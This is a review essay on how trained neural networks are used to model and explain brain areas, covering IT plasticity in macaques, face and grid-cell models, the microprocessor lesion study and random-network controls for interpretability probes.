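In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) asked whether networks could predict how a brain changes when an animal learns. They trained three macaques to distinguish eight objects, including a dog, a chair and a plane, and compared their inferior temporal cortex (IT) with that of three untrained macaques.

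Median selectivity for the objects was 63% higher at recording sites in the trained animals. A linear classifier was also 22.8% more accurate at identifying the objects from the trained animals' IT activity. The monkeys' performance improved far more than this, so most of the learning probably happened further along the pathway. The two groups were different animals, so individual variation could explain some of the difference, but the difference was larger than the researchers would expect from that alone.

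The researchers then trained 11 pretrained vision networks on the same 800 images they had used to train the monkeys. They used three training methods and varied settings such as the learning rate, which produced 660 networks. Of these, 208 performed about as well as the trained monkeys. In 59 of the 208, the layer corresponding to IT had changed by about as much as real IT on all three measures: selectivity, classifier accuracy, and how closely activity patterns clustered by object.

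The match on three measures could result from how the 59 networks were selected, so Sörensen and colleagues tested them on properties that were not used to select them. Training had made an object's position and size easier to read from the monkeys' IT, although the monkeys had no reason to learn either. It had not significantly changed information about the object's rotation. The 59 networks matched the changes in position and size information more closely than the other networks did, and both groups showed little change for rotation. These predictions concerned unexamined properties of existing recordings from the same six monkeys. A prediction made before training a new group of monkeys would be stronger evidence.

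Sörensen and colleagues conclude that learning in the visual pathway resembles gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights to reduce a loss. But all three training methods used gradient descent, and they produced matching networks at similar rates. The experiment therefore supports the idea that IT changes as part of a whole system improving at a task, but it gives little information about the rule by which synapses change.

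Networks have also helped to interpret the effects of brain damage. The perirhinal cortex lies just beyond IT, and neuroscientists disagree about whether it contributes to perception or only to memory. People with damage there do worse on some visual tasks. But macaques whose perirhinal cortex had been surgically removed classified pictures that blended cats with dogs as well as intact macaques did, and the experimenters concluded that the area plays no part in perception.

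*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* offers another explanation. The researchers, one of whom had run the macaque experiment, trained a linear classifier on activations from an IT-like layer of a network and tested it on the pictures the monkeys had seen. Averaged over pictures with the same blend, its choices matched those of both intact and operated monkeys almost perfectly (R² of 0.98 and 0.99). If activity in IT is enough for the task, removing perirhinal cortex, which lies beyond IT, should make no difference, so the experiment could not have shown whether perirhinal cortex contributes to perception. In earlier human experiments, by contrast, healthy people had outperformed such a network, while people with perirhinal damage had performed at about its level.

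The network's first match to the monkeys' choices was partly an artefact of near-duplicate pictures, and a classifier using raw pixels did almost as well. On blends unrelated to those in training, the network still predicted the monkeys' choices (R² of 0.87 to 0.88), but the pixels did not (0.05). The network predicted choices on individual pictures less well than one monkey's choices predicted another's, so it is a reasonable guide to how hard a task is overall but not to how a monkey sees a given picture.

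This explanation came after the lesion experiments, but it makes the testable prediction that removing the perirhinal cortex should impair monkeys' performance only on tasks where intact monkeys outperform the network.

### Can a network with the wrong mechanism control a brain?

Successful control may show only that a network is a good predictor. One of the researchers behind the 2019 experiment in V4, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, replied that the model is useful whether or not anyone understands how it works. That is true, and it matters for possible medical uses, but it concedes that successful control may not explain the mechanism.

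Experimenters can search for images that excite a neuron without any model of that neuron. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), a computer generated a batch of images, and the experimenters showed them to a macaque and scored each image by the neuron's firing rate. An optimiser used only these scores, with no information about how the neuron computes its response, to propose the next batch. The sentence experiment has a similar weakness. Tuckute and colleagues also predicted responses well with BERT-large, which uses the words after a given word as well as those before it, while GPT2-XL uses only those before. Successfully controlling responses would not have shown which of the two models is closer to the brain.

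Controlling neural activity with synthesised images does rule out some rival networks that predict well only for ordinary stimuli. Suppose two networks both predict that a neuron will fire about 10 times a second for most photographs, but for one synthesised image the first predicts 40 and the second 5. If the neuron fires 38 times, the result counts against the second network. Images designed to make candidate networks disagree are therefore more informative than images designed to make a neuron fire as much as possible. The network that predicts better may still have the wrong mechanism, as in any comparison between candidates.

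Testing a mechanism more directly means intervening on its parts. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, review a different kind of brain model, built from equations for populations of neurons, and argue for judging such models partly by which interventions they can represent. Some of these models have a parameter for how quickly inhibitory receptors act, which researchers can change to imitate a drug before comparing the result with recordings from people under anaesthesia. TRIBE v2 has no such parameter, because its weights connect films to blood oxygen and none of them represents a receptor. Even a model with the right parameter has limits because, as Bossard and colleagues acknowledge, several molecular changes can produce the same whole-brain activity.

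## Explaining brain organisation by what a network is trained to do

An encoding model can predict and even control a brain area's responses without explaining why the brain has that area. People have a patch of cortex that responds mainly to faces, and rats have neurons that fire when the animal reaches evenly spaced points on a floor. To find out what such features are for, neuroscientists train a network on a task and look for the feature in the trained network. If it appears without anyone building it in, they conclude that the brain has the feature because the task requires it.

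### The optimisation argument

The clearest statement of this strategy comes from Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*. They propose asking when networks optimised for a task share the behaviour and neural characteristics of people doing the same task. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The brain has a feature F.
2. Networks trained on task T develop F, although nobody built it in.
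3. Networks trained on other tasks, or not trained at all, do not develop F.
4. So the brain probably has F because evolution or experience optimised it for T.

The argument depends on a comparison with networks trained on other tasks. If feature F appears whatever the training, it may come from the architecture or the images, and task T does not explain it. The network need not learn as the brain does, because evolution and gradient descent could reach the same solution by different routes. The biological implausibility of backpropagation therefore matters less here than it would in a model of learning.

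The task is only part of such an explanation. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) proposed explaining neural circuits by three things that engineers specify when they build a network: an objective (the quantity that training improves), an architecture (how the units connect) and a learning rule (how the connections change). On this view, neuroscientists would not have to explain each neuron's tuning separately, because it should follow from these three. Yang and Wang include limits on the number of neurons and the amount of wiring among the constraints.

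Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesised that the brain optimises different cost functions in different areas and at different ages. If so, a researcher who finds a task that produces F also needs some reason to think that the area in question optimises that task's objective.

### Do hard tasks force similar solutions?

Two systems that solve the same problem may solve it differently, so the argument needs a reason to expect similar solutions. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed one in 2024, the contravariance principle. They argued that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, and the more alike those networks are likely to be. Many different networks can tell a black image from a white one, because checking almost any pixel is enough, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object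 from any angle.

Cao and Yamins left "hard" and "few" undefined. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) define difficulty mathematically and prove a version of the principle. They distinguish two ways a layer of one network can match a layer of another. In a linear match, a linear map turns one layer's activity into the other's, much as in an encoding model. In a unit-by-unit match, each unit has its own counterpart, whose activity is the same except for a change of scale.

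A linear match does not normally imply a unit-by-unit match. Suppose two units in network A compute the weighted sums z₁ and z₂, while their counterparts in network B compute z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A linear map converts one pair into the other, yet no unit in A matches a unit in B. If each sum then passes through a function that turns negative values into zero, A's activations bend where z₁ = 0 and where z₂ = 0, while B's bend where z₁ = −z₂ and where z₁ = z₂. No linear map can move a bend, so the linear match fails at the next layer if that layer uses these units. So if two networks match linearly both before and after the nonlinear step, the units that matter for the task must match one by one.

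The resulting theorem puts a lower limit on the share of units that match:

share of matched units ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of that architecture could use there and still do the task to a given standard. The number m is the measure of difficulty. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80, at least 80% must match. If the task requires only 5, the theorem guarantees 5%.

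A further theorem shows that if two networks match linearly at a late layer, and the layers before it are minimal (roughly, without redundant units), then the units match in those earlier layers. Exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the possible weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

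They acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether brains and networks are minimal, and whether learning steers networks towards the exceptions. Minimality looks doubtful for the networks in use, which usually have many more units than they need. In a layer of 1,000 units where the task requires 80, the guarantee falls to 8%. The spare units also explain how Huang and colleagues could alter a large network's internals while barely changing its outputs.

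Even if both assumptions hold, the theorems show only that systems solving the same hard task will resemble each other. The optimisation argument infers a shared task from a resemblance, which requires different tasks to produce different solutions. Judging by brain scores, they often don't. The best models in the fMRI comparison by Höfling and colleagues included one trained to match pictures with captions, one trained to estimate the three-dimensional layout of a scene and one trained to predict hidden parts of videos. A high score for any of them is therefore poor evidence that the visual cortex has that model's objective.

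### Separate processing for faces

Face recognition is the best-known case. The fusiform face area, which Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues discovered in the 1990s, responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. In 2022, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues asked whether a system that has to recognise both faces and objects would benefit from handling them separately (*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*).

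Researchers trained some networks on faces alone, some on objects alone and some on both. The images included more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of object, such as chairs and cheeseburgers. The networks trained on both learned to identify people and objects as a single task, and the training did not indicate which images were faces. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. In the networks trained on both, the early layers served both purposes, but disabling units in later layers showed that some had come to matter mainly for faces and others mainly for objects. The brain also separates the two at later stages of processing. In *An optimized solution for face recognition* (Michalowski, 2022), Kanwisher says the brain has a separate system for faces "because that is what an optimized solution looks like".

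The control networks make this a fairly strong case. Features learned for objects did not suffice for faces, which gives a reason for the separation. But the networks also separated other categories from objects to varying degrees, so it remains to be explained why the brain has conspicuous areas for only a few of them. The argument also does not explain why face-selective neurons sit together in a patch, because the units that split up in these networks have no positions on anything like a sheet of cortex and so cannot cluster.

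Selectivity for faces is also easier to obtain than separate processing of faces. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of AlexNet and showed it faces and 15 other classes of image. Some units in its last convolutional layer responded selectively to faces. The network had not learned any task, so a task cannot explain this selectivity. This weakens the inference from face-selective neurons alone that the brain is optimised for faces. It is less of a problem for Dobs and colleagues, whose networks had to tell individual people apart.

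*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) questions what the selectivity consists of. Khosla and Wehbe trained networks from scratch to predict fMRI responses in four areas, including the face area and an area for written words, without labels for what the pictures showed. The networks predicted the responses about as well as a network trained to classify a million photographs. To find out what each modelled voxel responded to, they ran a separate set of labelled photographs through the networks and measured how much the parts of a picture that activated the voxel overlapped with each labelled object. The best match was "heads" for the face area and "signboards" for the word area.

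Khosla and Wehbe then retrained the networks without any images from an area's preferred category. Most of the selectivity remained. For example, a network trained without faces still developed units that responded preferentially to them. They infer that these areas are sensitive to general visual patterns that happen to be typical of faces or words, and do not contain machinery reserved for one category.

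That conclusion describes what the areas respond to but doesn't explain how they came to respond that way. The networks were trained without images of faces, but on the brain responses of people who had seen faces all their lives. A lifetime of recognising faces could have produced filters in those people's brains that also respond, more weakly, to a clock or a car bumper. The result therefore fits a task-based explanation, provided that the task shapes general-purpose filters rather than a dedicated face module.

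### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells show how the argument can go wrong. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, beside the hippocampus. Each one fires whenever the animal crosses any of a set of points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Place cells, in the hippocampus, typically fire at a single spot. Many neuroscientists believe that grid cells help an animal track its position by adding up its movements, a process called path integration.

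Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to track a simulated rat's position. At each moment the network received the rat's speed and rate of turning, and it had to output the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal which way the head is facing. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like firing. Learning to track position seemed to be enough to produce grid cells.

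*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) explained the result mathematically. The activity of the simulated place cells is equivalent to a sum of waves across the floor, and training favours the strongest wavelength in that sum. If activations cannot be negative, the network does best by combining three waves of that wavelength at 60 degrees to one another. Their peaks coincide at the points of a triangular lattice, spaced 2/√3 times the wavelength apart, so a wavelength of 50 centimetres would put the peaks about 58 centimetres apart.

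The theory also implies that the lattice depends on the simulated place cells, which the researchers had designed. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected to this dependence in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). They trained thousands of networks with different architectures and settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid cells. The lattice appeared when the simulated place cells had a ring of suppression around the spot where they fired, and only for suitable widths. Networks that had to output plain bell-shaped place fields, or the animal's coordinates, learned the task without developing a lattice. The width that the experimenters chose also determined the lattice's spacing.

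Sorscher and colleagues, now including Yamins and Nayebi, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that their theory correctly predicts the conditions in which grid cells reliably emerge and those in which they do not. Schaeffer and colleagues had trained many networks outside the conditions that favour grid cells, they argued, so the failure of those networks to develop them did not show that the result was fragile.

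The two groups largely agree about which networks develop grid cells, but disagree about what that explains. The objection is right that the task alone does not explain grid cells, since a network can track position without them. The narrower claim in the reply is that grid cells emerge when a network learns path integration with a particular kind of output and its activity cannot be negative. To apply this to rats, a neuroscientist would need evidence that real place cells have the profile required of the network's output.

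Later work weakened the simple claim further. Schøyen, Lepperød and colleagues reported in 2023 that virtual agents trained to track their position relied on cells other than their grid cells to do so. In the same year, Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others obtained grid cells with several distinct spacings, as in real animals, by training networks on a different objective, without simulated place cells as targets. This matched the brain more closely, so the original objective was not the only candidate explanation.

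### Does vision need a hierarchy?

The layers of vision networks match the visual areas in order. By an optimisation argument, the brain processes images in successive stages because recognising objects requires it. St-Yves and colleagues tested part of this inference with their two networks trained directly on fMRI responses. One network used a single branch for V1 to V4, and the other used a separate branch for each area. The two were almost equally accurate in V1 to V3, but in V4 the separate branch made better predictions for 68% of voxels.

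The researchers tested three possible meanings of "hierarchy", one of which is that later areas need more processing steps. In the single-branch network, the share of predictive accuracy that depended on the lower half of the layers fell from about 60% for V1 to 30% for V4, as expected if later areas need more steps. In the network with separate branches, that share was about 75% for V1 through V3 and over 90% for V4, so V4 needed no more steps than V1.

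Another meaning is that later areas build on the features of earlier ones. If so, a network trained on V4 should contain the features needed to predict V1, but a network trained on V1 should not predict V4. St-Yves and colleagues tested this by freezing the features learned for each area and fitting new readouts for the others. They summarised the results in an index, where 1 means strict dependence and 0 means none. The single-branch network scored 0.9 and the separate branches scored 0.3.

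Only the growth of receptive fields, the regions of the image that affect a response, appeared in both networks. This suggests why single-branch networks match the brain's order. Units in deeper layers draw on wider regions of the image, as do neurons in later visual areas. The hierarchy is therefore partly built into a single-branch network, which will tend to use its deeper layers for V4 whether or not V4 requires more processing.

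*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, a 2016 study using fMRI and MEG, found that a network's architecture alone gave it some similarity to the brain, but that the order of its layers matched the order of brain areas only after training on real-world categories. St-Yves and colleagues trained their networks to predict brain responses, so they did not show that a system could recognise objects equally well without a hierarchy. Nor do they suggest that the brain is wired like their separate branches. Deleting the V1 branch would leave the others intact, whereas removing V1 from a brain would abolish activity in V2 to V4. They did show that the responses in V1 to V4 are also compatible with the areas serving several independent functions instead of being successive steps towards one.

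### Varying the task and predicting something new

The grid-cell dispute arose because a feature that seemed to come from the task depended on other modelling choices. Researchers can guard against this by changing one choice at a time. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, used this approach to study several peculiarities of human face recognition, such as why faces are much harder to recognise upside down. Networks trained to identify faces also had this difficulty, but networks trained to classify objects did not, even when they had also learned to detect faces and had seen as many of them. The effect therefore depended on training to tell faces apart, not just on exposure to them.

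Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, used the same approach to ask why people see faces in objects such as electrical sockets. They trained networks on different combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects, then compared them with MEG recordings. Networks whose training included categorising objects represented these illusory faces more like the brain does, so face recognition alone would be an incomplete explanation.

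Researchers also need to vary the training data, because a network may need a different objective to learn from what a child sees. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. Their model learned to predict a video frame from an earlier frame and a few patches of the frame itself. It answered nearly all the questions correctly in most categories of a test about how objects move and support one another. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of a video in a more abstract form, did about as well after training on a large video collection, but not after training on the children's videos. Comparing the two objectives only on large collections would have given little reason to prefer either as an account of how children learn.

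Varying the choices shows what a feature depends on in networks, but not whether the brain has the feature for the same reason. The best evidence for that is a successful prediction about something the researchers did not already know. Dobs and colleagues attribute the difficulty of recognising upside-down faces to learning to distinguish many similar things that are nearly always upright. If they are right, the difficulty should not be limited to faces. They trained a network to distinguish models of car, and it did worse on upside-down cars. A network trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones. The account also predicts that people who have spent years telling cars apart should show a larger drop in performance than other people when the cars are upside down, which can be tested without a network.

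## Testing neuroscience methods on a microprocessor and other known machines

When an analysis of brain recordings suggests that one area drives another, neuroscientists have no known answer to check it against. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a vicious circle in which researchers don't know whether their algorithms will be useful because they lack the data, and don't know whether the data will be useful because they can't test the algorithms. One way out is to try the methods on a machine that engineers understand, as Jonas and Konrad Kording did with a microprocessor.

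The idea comes from *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), an essay about molecular biology in which Yuri Lazebnik imagined biologists studying radios as they study cells. They would fire metal particles at many identical radios from close range and note which damaged parts went with which faults. Lazebnik's test of whether someone understands a radio was whether they can repair a broken one. Several neuroscientists later proposed similar thought experiments about computers, and *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) credits one of them, by Brown, as the forerunner of the chip study.

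### What an engineer knows about the chip

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version was used in the Atari game console. A team of enthusiasts dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. Their wiring diagram was accurate enough to simulate the chip running commercial video games. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each and could record the state of every transistor and wire throughout.

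An electrical engineer would explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add two registers, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, which adds the numbers and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for eight-digit binary numbers, which is built from one-digit adders, which are built from logic gates made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards this hierarchy.

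### What the methods found

They began with the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for brain tissue to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. One type contained the transistors that store digital states, two others worked mostly as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These regularities are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and in a brain the same groups would probably be mistaken for cell types.

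In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

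Of the games tested, removing certain transistors stops only Donkey Kong, but those transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would hold for other games. It would therefore be a mistake to call the transistors specialised for Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist might draw that conclusion about a part of the brain whose loss abolished just one behaviour.

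To compare transistors with neurons, they counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel the chip had sent to the screen. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, some with a single peak. None of the five they singled out has a direct role in setting pixel brightness. The tuning probably arose because brightness and activity both change from one stage of the game to the next, the same kind of confound as word length in brain scores.

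They also looked at which of 64 transistors switched together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were nearly uncorrelated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them switched at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in groups of neurons and hoped to use it to learn how neurons interact. The chip's transistors interact in simple ways, but these statistics gave no indication of how.

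Activity averaged over whole regions of the chip, to imitate fMRI and recordings of the summed voltage of many nearby neurons, looked even more like brain data. Each region had its own rhythms, and fluctuations were weaker at higher frequencies, roughly following a power law. Neuroscientists often take such a power law as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself near a tipping point between two kinds of behaviour. There is little reason to think the chip does this, and its rhythms are by-products of the computation.

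Granger causality is a method for inferring which regions influence which others. A signal X "Granger-causes" a signal Y if adding X's past to Y's own past improves predictions of Y. Suppose predictions from Y's past alone have an error variance of 4, and adding X's past lowers it to 3. X carries information about Y's future, but it need not influence Y, because a clock signal that reached X slightly before Y could have the same effect. Applied to five regions of the chip, the method correctly linked the decoder to the status bits and the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also linked two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

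The most successful method was non-negative matrix factorisation, which compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few time courses. It approximates the activity table X by a product WH, where H contains the time courses and W describes how strongly each transistor follows each one. Jonas and Kording used six time courses and correlated each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One followed the chip's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. However, they chose six because it gave the most interpretable results, and they could name the time courses only because they had the list of 25 signals. Knowing that the chip has a clock and uses memory also explains little about how it computes.

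### From the chip to the brain

The argument of the paper rests on three premises:

1. Applied to the chip, the methods gave results that resemble those from brains.
2. The methods did not reveal the chip's known hierarchy.
3. Nothing suggests that the methods work better on brains.

Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods may not lead to an understanding of the brain, however much data neuroscientists collect. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, when Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some people told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man.

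The chip data resemble brain data partly because the researchers had to convert the chip's switching into spikes before they could apply the methods, as they acknowledge. But the resemblance also supports a narrower conclusion, even if chips are not like brains. If a machine that is not in a critical state can produce a power-law spectrum, then the spectrum alone is weak evidence that a brain is in a critical state. Similarly, a neuron's tuning to brightness is weak evidence that it computes brightness. A single counterexample shows that such an inference can fail, but not how often it fails in brains.

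The failure to recover the hierarchy is harder to judge, because Jonas and Kording used the methods rather crudely. Their simulator was too slow to play the games and had no game controls, so they recorded only the games starting up. They also treated a whole game as one behaviour, whereas a skilled experimenter tries to isolate a single function. They concede both points, and suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation. They add that an experimenter who already understood binary numbers might have been able to search for an adder.

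Kording lists possible remedies in his slides for a talk on the project, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?* Tuning curves might work if researchers ran many programs and related each transistor's activity to the instructions. Dimensionality reduction would need far more data from far more varied states. Kording wrote only "No idea!" for regional averages and Granger causality.

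More systematic experiments might do better. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes varying the voltage on a single transistor and watching its output, then repeating this with a handful of transistors until the logic gates are clear, and then with larger circuits such as adders. Together with the wiring diagram, these experiments would probably reveal the chip's hierarchy. But they depend on identifying the right modules at each step, and Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has such a hierarchy.

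Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University, quoted in Communications of the ACM, objects that one group's failure with a chip can't be compared to a whole field's decades of work on the brain with specialised tools and theories. This is a fair objection to a pessimistic reading of the paper. But Lewicki agrees that data are not sufficient without theory, and Jonas and Kording don't claim that the task is impossible, only that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

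Some of the findings were correct. But Granger causality produced both correct and incorrect links, and only someone who already knew the chip could tell them apart.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the methods work better on brains. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading", and listed several differences between brains and the chip. Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, and they have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. They evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. Brains also have no separate software, because learning changes the circuits themselves.

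The brain's variability and redundancy make it harder to study with these methods. Random variation hides small effects, and a lesion may change nothing because another circuit compensates. Jonas and Kording similarly argue that the chip should be easier to analyse than the brain because it is small and deterministic, has one kind of component and is open to any experiment.

Brains, however, have no separate software, which is a reason to expect neuroscience methods to reveal more about them. The 6502 is a general-purpose chip. The program for Donkey Kong sits in memory outside it, and the same transistors run every game, so there is no reason for any transistor to correspond to a gorilla or a barrel. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, by the neuroscientist vigji, points out that engineers design each level of a computer so that people working on the others can ignore it. Learning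 doesn't separate levels this way, because it can improve the whole brain's behaviour only by adjusting neurons and their connections. Neurons' activity should therefore reflect the animal's surroundings and behaviour more closely than a transistor's activity reflects the game. Some neurons respond to a particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and experimenters have selectively erased memories in animals. Trained networks, which also change gradually, contain many interpretable units too.

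This considerably weakens the third premise for tuning curves and lesions. But finding that a neuron tracks something, or that removing it impairs something, is still far from explaining how the brain computes. vigji agrees that neuroscientists cannot yet explain behaviour as clearly as a mechanic can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

Results from brains can also be confusing. Benster describes an experiment in which researchers recorded nearly every neuron in larval zebrafish and then destroyed small groups of them with a laser. Destroying one area that was supposedly important for swimming made the fish swim more often. More broadly, Rubinov (2023) argues in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* that many analyses do not test new hypotheses against established facts, so some present existing knowledge as a discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected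 more than 3,000 studies.

Brains evolved and microprocessors were designed, but this difference matters less than it seems, at least for the standard methods. Evolutionary history provides evidence about why a brain is built as it is, but it only helps an analysis that uses it, and *Neuroscience needs evolution* argues that much of systems neuroscience proceeds almost as if that history did not exist.

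### Trained networks as a test bed

A trained network avoids several of these objections because its abilities, like a brain's, come from changes to its connections. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes using such networks to test the methods. The networks only have to satisfy a method's assumptions and don't have to work as brains do, just as a good method should work on two species that solve a task differently.

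Lindsay considers it an advantage that researchers who test a method on a trained network don't know the network's algorithm. Researchers who know the answer can steer an analysis towards it without noticing. Test systems with known answers also tend to be simple, so they favour methods that find the kind of mechanism people already expect. For instance, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) used a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confined its activity to six dimensions. A network trained on a hard task may work in a way that nobody has thought of, and revealing it would be a more convincing test of a method.

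Lindsay would turn the result into a hypothesis and test it with another experiment, rather than compare the result with a known answer. Her example is a network that names handwritten digits despite various kinds of visual noise. Demixed principal component analysis is meant to separate a layer's activity into patterns that depend on the digit and patterns that depend on the noise. If this works, the researcher can hypothesise that the noise patterns play no part in naming the digit. Deleting them should then make the network more accurate.

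Lindsay grades a method by how far it gets in this process. The lowest grade is for uninterpretable results, the second for results that offer some intuition but suggest no further experiment, the third for results that do suggest one, and the highest for results that the further experiment confirms. She also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every outcome, since otherwise the failures would go unpublished.

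This is a good test of whether a hypothesis is useful but a weaker test of whether it is true, because an incorrect account can still predict the outcome of one experiment. It is also hard to tell what a method has missed. Jonas and Kording noticed that the link from the accumulator to the registers was missing from their results because they knew it existed, and in a trained network they might never have looked for it. The chip also remains useful for testing methods that depend on rhythms or regional averages, which Lindsay notes are difficult to reproduce properly in artificial networks.

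Methods need to be tested on machines that are already understood because a satisfying explanation may be wrong. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver: "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that in research on artificial networks, methods that appeal to intuition, such as highlighting the "important" parts of an image, have sometimes led to illusory progress.

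*Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (Lindsay and Bau, 2023) renewed the case for testing neuroscience methods on artificial networks. Some familiar methods have so far done poorly in such tests. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*, Lindsay's team found that some units in an image network responded only to certain objects but had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things. Lindsay also describes a 2019 study of recurrent networks by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, in which representational similarity partly reflected features of the networks that were unrelated to their function. Some analyses of how the networks' activity changed over time gave more consistent insight into the computation. Model recovery, another test of this kind, showed that brain scores can favour the wrong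 architecture.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

Researchers can also test a method on a system that they know lacks the mechanism in question. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the task, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many voxels at once. Without this correction, about 500 of every 10,000 voxels will seem to respond by chance at a 5% threshold.

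In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that research on artificial networks has the same problem. They list five kinds of method that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, including maps of the important parts of an image, searches for circuits, and probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a sentence is positive, from a network's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that neuroscientists have long used essentially the same method on fMRI data, where it is called multi-voxel pattern analysis.

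The remedy Méloux and colleagues propose is to run the whole analysis again on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If B is the number of random networks and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, of which three do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

They applied this test to BERT, an early language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model distinguished positive sentences from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random networks. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "wonderful".

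Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. Méloux and colleagues stress that the other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already present in the words themselves. The comparison measures what training added, so it can refute the claim that a network learned to compute something, but it can't show that the information is absent.

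The third test by Méloux and colleagues concerned a well-known result by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had used probes to read the locations of places from a language model's activations. In a small model called Pythia-160m, the learned lists of numbers that represent place names at the input already explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. The controls kept these lists but randomised the layers above, and the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers explained more of the variance than the random ones, and the difference was clear in the later layers. The model therefore develops a representation of location beyond its input, but comparing the probe only with guessing would have exaggerated the later layers' contribution.

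Tests on random networks reveal only some errors. Several explanations can also fit the same trained network. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Silencing either part alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal, so a researcher who lesioned them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that produces the output could report A alone or B alone, and both answers would fit equally well.

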